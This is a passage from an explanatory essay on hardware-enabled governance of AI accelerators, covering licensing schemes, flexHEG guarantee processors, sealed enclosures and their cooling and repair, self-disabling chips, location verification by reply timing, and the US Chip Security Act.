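Petrie and Aarne want the cost of getting around the hardware to exceed the benefit for most actors in most circumstances, but they don't require the hardware to be unbreakable. They think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost per additional device is hard to estimate. It is therefore unclear whether today's enclosures meet this standard against a state.

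That cost, c, largely determines the result for a big fleet. With the other figures in the example unchanged, a state could free 100,000 accelerators for $15 million if c were $50. If c were $50,000, freeing them would cost about $5 billion, well above the $3 billion price of the accelerators themselves.

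## Protecting AI accelerators against their owners

Nobody knows yet what it would cost to remove an accelerator's restrictions, because the hardware that would enforce them is still mostly a proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses several kinds of mechanism, which differ in what an owner would gain by breaking them.

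| What the hardware does | Example of a rule | What the owner gains by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its location | Keep these chips out of certain countries | Chips that appear to be somewhere else |
| Reports its use | Declare every large training run | A hidden training run |
| Stops without a current licence | Run only with a regulator's approval | Chips that run without approval |
| Enforces a limit | Connect no more than a set number of chips | A larger cluster |

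### Licences and the CNAS security module

Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) proposed a licensing scheme in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A security module on each accelerator would check that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. Leading chips already had many of the features the scheme needs, such as secure boot, but makers would have to strengthen those features against owners with physical access.

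In a typical licensing scheme, the chip generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The licensor signs the nonce together with the terms of the licence, and the chip checks the signature before it runs. Each licence needs a new nonce, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.

If an accelerator relies on one security module, an attacker has only one target to disable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks through the chip instead. If disabling one block with a focused ion beam took ten minutes (an invented figure), disabling 2,000 would take about two weeks of continuous work per chip, making the attack much more expensive to repeat.

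The scheme requires each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. This could worry the operator of a data centre that is deliberately cut off from the internet, because 10 kilobytes is enough to smuggle out about 300 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

### A processor that checks the work

A licence controls whether a chip runs, but it doesn't show what it computes. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to do both. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the proposal from Petrie and Aarne. In their design, a "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and accelerator from tampering.

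If a developer has promised to train a model with no more than a certain amount of computation, the guarantee processor could count the operations and sign a certificate that the developer kept the promise. The certificate needn't reveal the model or its training data. The processor could count the operations by reading the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic or power use. Using several of these would make cheating harder, since the owner would have to falsify them all consistently.

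The processor could also repeat some of the calculations to check that the accelerator reports them accurately. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 similar processing units, so checking one unit's work would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, and each one, viewed alone, seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest an "interlock", in which all data entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor. Before a job starts, the owner declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then creates an encryption key and sends it only to the approved recipients. An accelerator outside the group may receive the data but can't decrypt them, so the rules can cap the size of a cluster.

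To save time, each accelerator uses one key for everything it sends during the job. An owner who breaks into one accelerator therefore gets the keys of every accelerator that sends it data, and could read or fake their messages. Periodically signing the traffic with each device's private key would make fake messages easier to detect, but wouldn't stop the owner from reading the data.

### Getting 1,200 watts out of a sealed box

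A conventional HSM can sit in a block of resin because it produces little heat. Nvidia's B200 accelerator produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater.

A designer could put the tamper-sensing mesh between the chip and its cooler, but all the heat would then have to pass through the mesh. The temperature difference across such a layer is

ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

where P is the heat in watts, t the thickness of the layer, A its area and k how well the material conducts heat. Take a plastic film 0.1 millimetres thick on a chip of 16 square centimetres. For a typical plastic, k is about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so the chip would have to be 375°C hotter than its cooler. A layer of silicon of the same thickness would add only half a degree. The flexible plastic meshes in today's enclosures therefore can't go there, and a replacement would have to be far thinner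 or made from a material that conducts heat well.

The cooler can instead go inside the enclosure, with the coolant carrying heat across the boundary. Removing 1,200 watts takes about 66 litres of air a second if the air warms by 15°C, or 1.7 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10°C. Air needs large openings, which could also admit a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape.

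Water pipes could pass through a similar barrier. Alternatively, water could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside through a heat exchanger in the wall. The closed loop looks safer because no pipe leads from outside to the chip. But it would probably put a pump and several joints inside, where nobody could repair them. The heat exchangers for a rack of 72 such chips would also have to transfer 86 kilowatts.

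### Chip, board, rack or building

The enclosure could surround anything from one chip to a whole data centre.

| Boundary | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Protection starts early in the supply chain, and an attacker probably needs a focused ion beam | The chip's maker has to redesign it |
| Board | One break frees only one accelerator | A minor fault on the board can waste an expensive chip |
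| Tray or rack | Fits standard equipment and is quicker to deploy | One break frees many accelerators, and more parts can fail inside |
| Data centre | The chips stay as they are | The owner's staff work inside the boundary |

Smaller enclosures also need more encryption, because more of the data crosses their boundary. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with nearby accelerators over Nvidia's fast links would take about 3% of its computing power. Encrypting the traffic between the chip and its own memory would take about 11%, so it helps that both are in the same package. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce both figures.

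Repairs are a bigger problem for a sealed rack. Some of the best-known failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory in 54 days. Over a year, that comes to about 9 faults per 100 GPUs:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

A rack of 72 accelerators would then have about 6.5 faults a year. These faults interrupt training, but a restart may clear some of them. The table shows how much depends on the share that needs a repair.

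| Share of faults that need a repair | Average time between repairs in a 72-chip rack | Chips lost in four years if nobody opens it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 weeks | 22 |
| One in five | 9 months | 5 |
| One in twenty | 3 years | 1 |

These estimates leave out cables, pumps and power supplies, which would add to the repairs. Newer racks may be more or less reliable than Meta's H100s. But if one fault in five needs a repair, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would have to open about five racks a day, exposing 72 chips each time to whoever does the work.

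Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a sealed rack keeps working after a few fail. This is easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in the grids that Google uses for its own accelerators. If one fault in five is permanent and faults are independent, ten spares would be enough for about 97% of racks to last four years.

Ten spares would raise the cost of the accelerators by 14%. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that owners might accept an extra 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level political support. Ten spares would therefore probably need a government's backing.

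### Disabling the chip

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable an accelerator permanently when someone breaks into its enclosure. The speeds in the table are rough estimates from the physics, not measurements.

| Response | How it works | Speed | Adding it to existing accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitor discharge | Sends a damaging voltage through critical parts of the chip | Microseconds to milliseconds | Fairly easy |
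| Antifuses | Permanently connects tiny links throughout the chip, so that it no longer works | Depends on how many links it sets at once | Impossible, because they are part of the chip |
| Reactive material | Burns on the chip's surface and destroys the circuits | Milliseconds | Perhaps possible, but experimental |

The capacitors would charge while the accelerator is running, so an owner could switch it off, wait for the charge to leak away and then open the enclosure, unless a battery kept the capacitors charged. Antifuses also need a source of high voltage. If each took 10 microseconds to set, setting a million one at a time would take 10 seconds, which is far too slow, so the chip would have to set thousands at once.

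Reactive material such as nanothermite needs only a small electrical pulse to ignite, and a battery can remain able to supply that pulse for years. But the heat might damage neighbouring equipment, and shipping companies may object to carrying thousands of chips that can ignite themselves.

A false alarm would permanently destroy the accelerator with any of the three methods. In a rack-sized enclosure, one faulty sensor could destroy 72 accelerators, worth about $2.2 million at $30,000 each. Capacitors look like the best choice for existing accelerators, and antifuses for future ones, because they act inside the chip and add nothing flammable.

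Erasing a key would be quicker and cheaper, but it may not stop the chip. Suppose the accelerator stores its firmware encrypted with a key from the enclosure's PUF. Drilling through the enclosure destroys the key and makes the stored firmware unreadable, but the owner could then load an unencrypted copy from somewhere else. Secure boot wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the copy is the maker's genuine firmware with a valid signature.

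Once the owner has that copy, they can restart every accelerator of the same model, and one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak it. Petrie and Aarne also consider encrypting the settings that tune an accelerator. Settings unique to each chip would help more than shared firmware, since a leak would let the owner restart only one accelerator, but a capable owner might be able to measure the settings again.

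### How far development has got

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. When they wrote in April 2025, a prototype could measure an accelerator's power use in fine detail. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on software that uses TEEs to keep a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Such software is quick to deploy, but the owner can run other software instead, and cheap interposers have since weakened the attestations it relies on.

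No one seems to have published a test in which outsiders attacked a complete flexHEG enclosure around a working accelerator. In April 2026 Ansari still rated TEEs on accelerators as needing research before governments could rely on them to enforce rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic about using existing hardware to protect model weights, but also says that full governance built into chips is "not yet available for most hardware".

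Even a finished design would take years to matter. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading accelerators would take 1 to 4 years. Judging by past trends, older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start serious work. If they had started in December 2026, the new hardware would have replaced older chips for the most advanced AI between mid-2030 and late 2034.

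The second stage depends on how fast the world adds computing power. If the total grows g-fold a year and every new chip has the hardware, the older chips' share after t years is

share = 1 / gᵗ

With 2.3-fold growth, the older chips fall to 10% of the total in 2.8 years. With 1.5-fold growth, this takes 5.7 years.

Fitting the hardware to existing accelerators would be faster. The guarantee processor could replace the network card or plug into a spare slot, and another company could build it without much help from the chip's designer. But the owner could more easily disconnect it or feed it false data, so it would depend even more on the enclosure.

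### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Checking a chip's location asks much less of the hardware. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning wouldn't work well, because the signals are too weak to get into data centres and easy to fake. The delay is harder to fake, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

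d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply after 4 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 600 kilometres. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make a distant chip answer sooner.

However, the owner could extract the chip's key, leave it on a small computer near the server and ship the chip abroad. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each GPU by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. The method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. It would still have to work on large fleets and against owners who try to imitate a fingerprint.

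The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and its *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours timing the replies. A more recent and more cautious assessment, *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and concluded that timed replies, backed by physical inspections, were the strongest practical option.

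CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies test different methods before the government chooses one, and having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This approach seems sensible for a method that may catch careless smugglers but miss those who can extract keys.

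### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting American AI chips to China. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required high-performance chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The Chip Security Act would not require special hardware. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would have given the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism on exported chips, using techniques already feasible when the bill became law. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep.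 Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) also lists company statements and timed location signals.

None of these options has to be tamperproof. The toughest, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), would make a GPU signal its location when it comes online. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, though the Commerce Department could require them to be.

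The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

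Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. But Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told a Senate committee on 3 December that the company had deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Reporting a chip's location therefore looks feasible, though the industry may be right that the reports are untested against an owner who wants to falsify them.

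Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects to the whole approach, arguing that it doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips. O'Gara and colleagues, however, see a possible benefit for the industry, because reliable location checks might persuade governments not to extend export controls to more countries.

By early December the bill was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) confirmed that the defence bill text released on 8 December included it. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld,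 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The defence bill's wording may differ from the March version, so the list of accepted mechanisms could still change.

### Who controls the switch

Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The Center for AI Safety responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids such features. However, the passage it quotes only bars interpreting the bill as *requiring* a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. A chipmaker could apparently still add either voluntarily.

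The concern is more serious for flexHEGs and licences, which are meant to control what a chip does. A guarantee processor that can read an accelerator's memory can read the model weights, so a hidden flaw could expose a developer's most valuable secrets. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use such hardware for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activity. Allowing the processor to send only short certificates would limit the damage, if the owner could be sure that it sends nothing else.

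A licensor could also abuse its power by refusing to renew licences during a trade dispute or a war. An accidental failure of the licensing system might have a similar effect. If licences last 30 days and expire evenly through the month, a three-day failure would stop about 10% of the chips, unless their owners had renewed early.

A thief who stole the licensor's signing key could license every chip to run. If the chips instead ran until they received a signed command to stop, the thief could shut them all down.

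Requiring three of five bodies to sign each licence reduces both dangers, because three of them would have to cooperate either to stop the chips or to let a cheat carry on. If all five had to sign, any one of them could stop the chips, and if one signature were enough, any one could let a cheat carry on.

Rival countries would also have to trust the enclosure, and mathematical proofs are less help there than with software. In *Part III* of the flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each side could build the enclosures for the other side's chips, which would give both a reason to make them strong. They don't recommend this for the guarantee processor, because its designer could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other side's chips.

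Each side could supply its own security processor, and the accelerator would run only if the two agreed. By one estimate, this duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. It would prevent either side from secretly loosening the rules, but either could still stop the accelerator by making its own processor disagree. A third processor and a majority vote would remove that power, provided the two sides could find someone they both trusted to build it.
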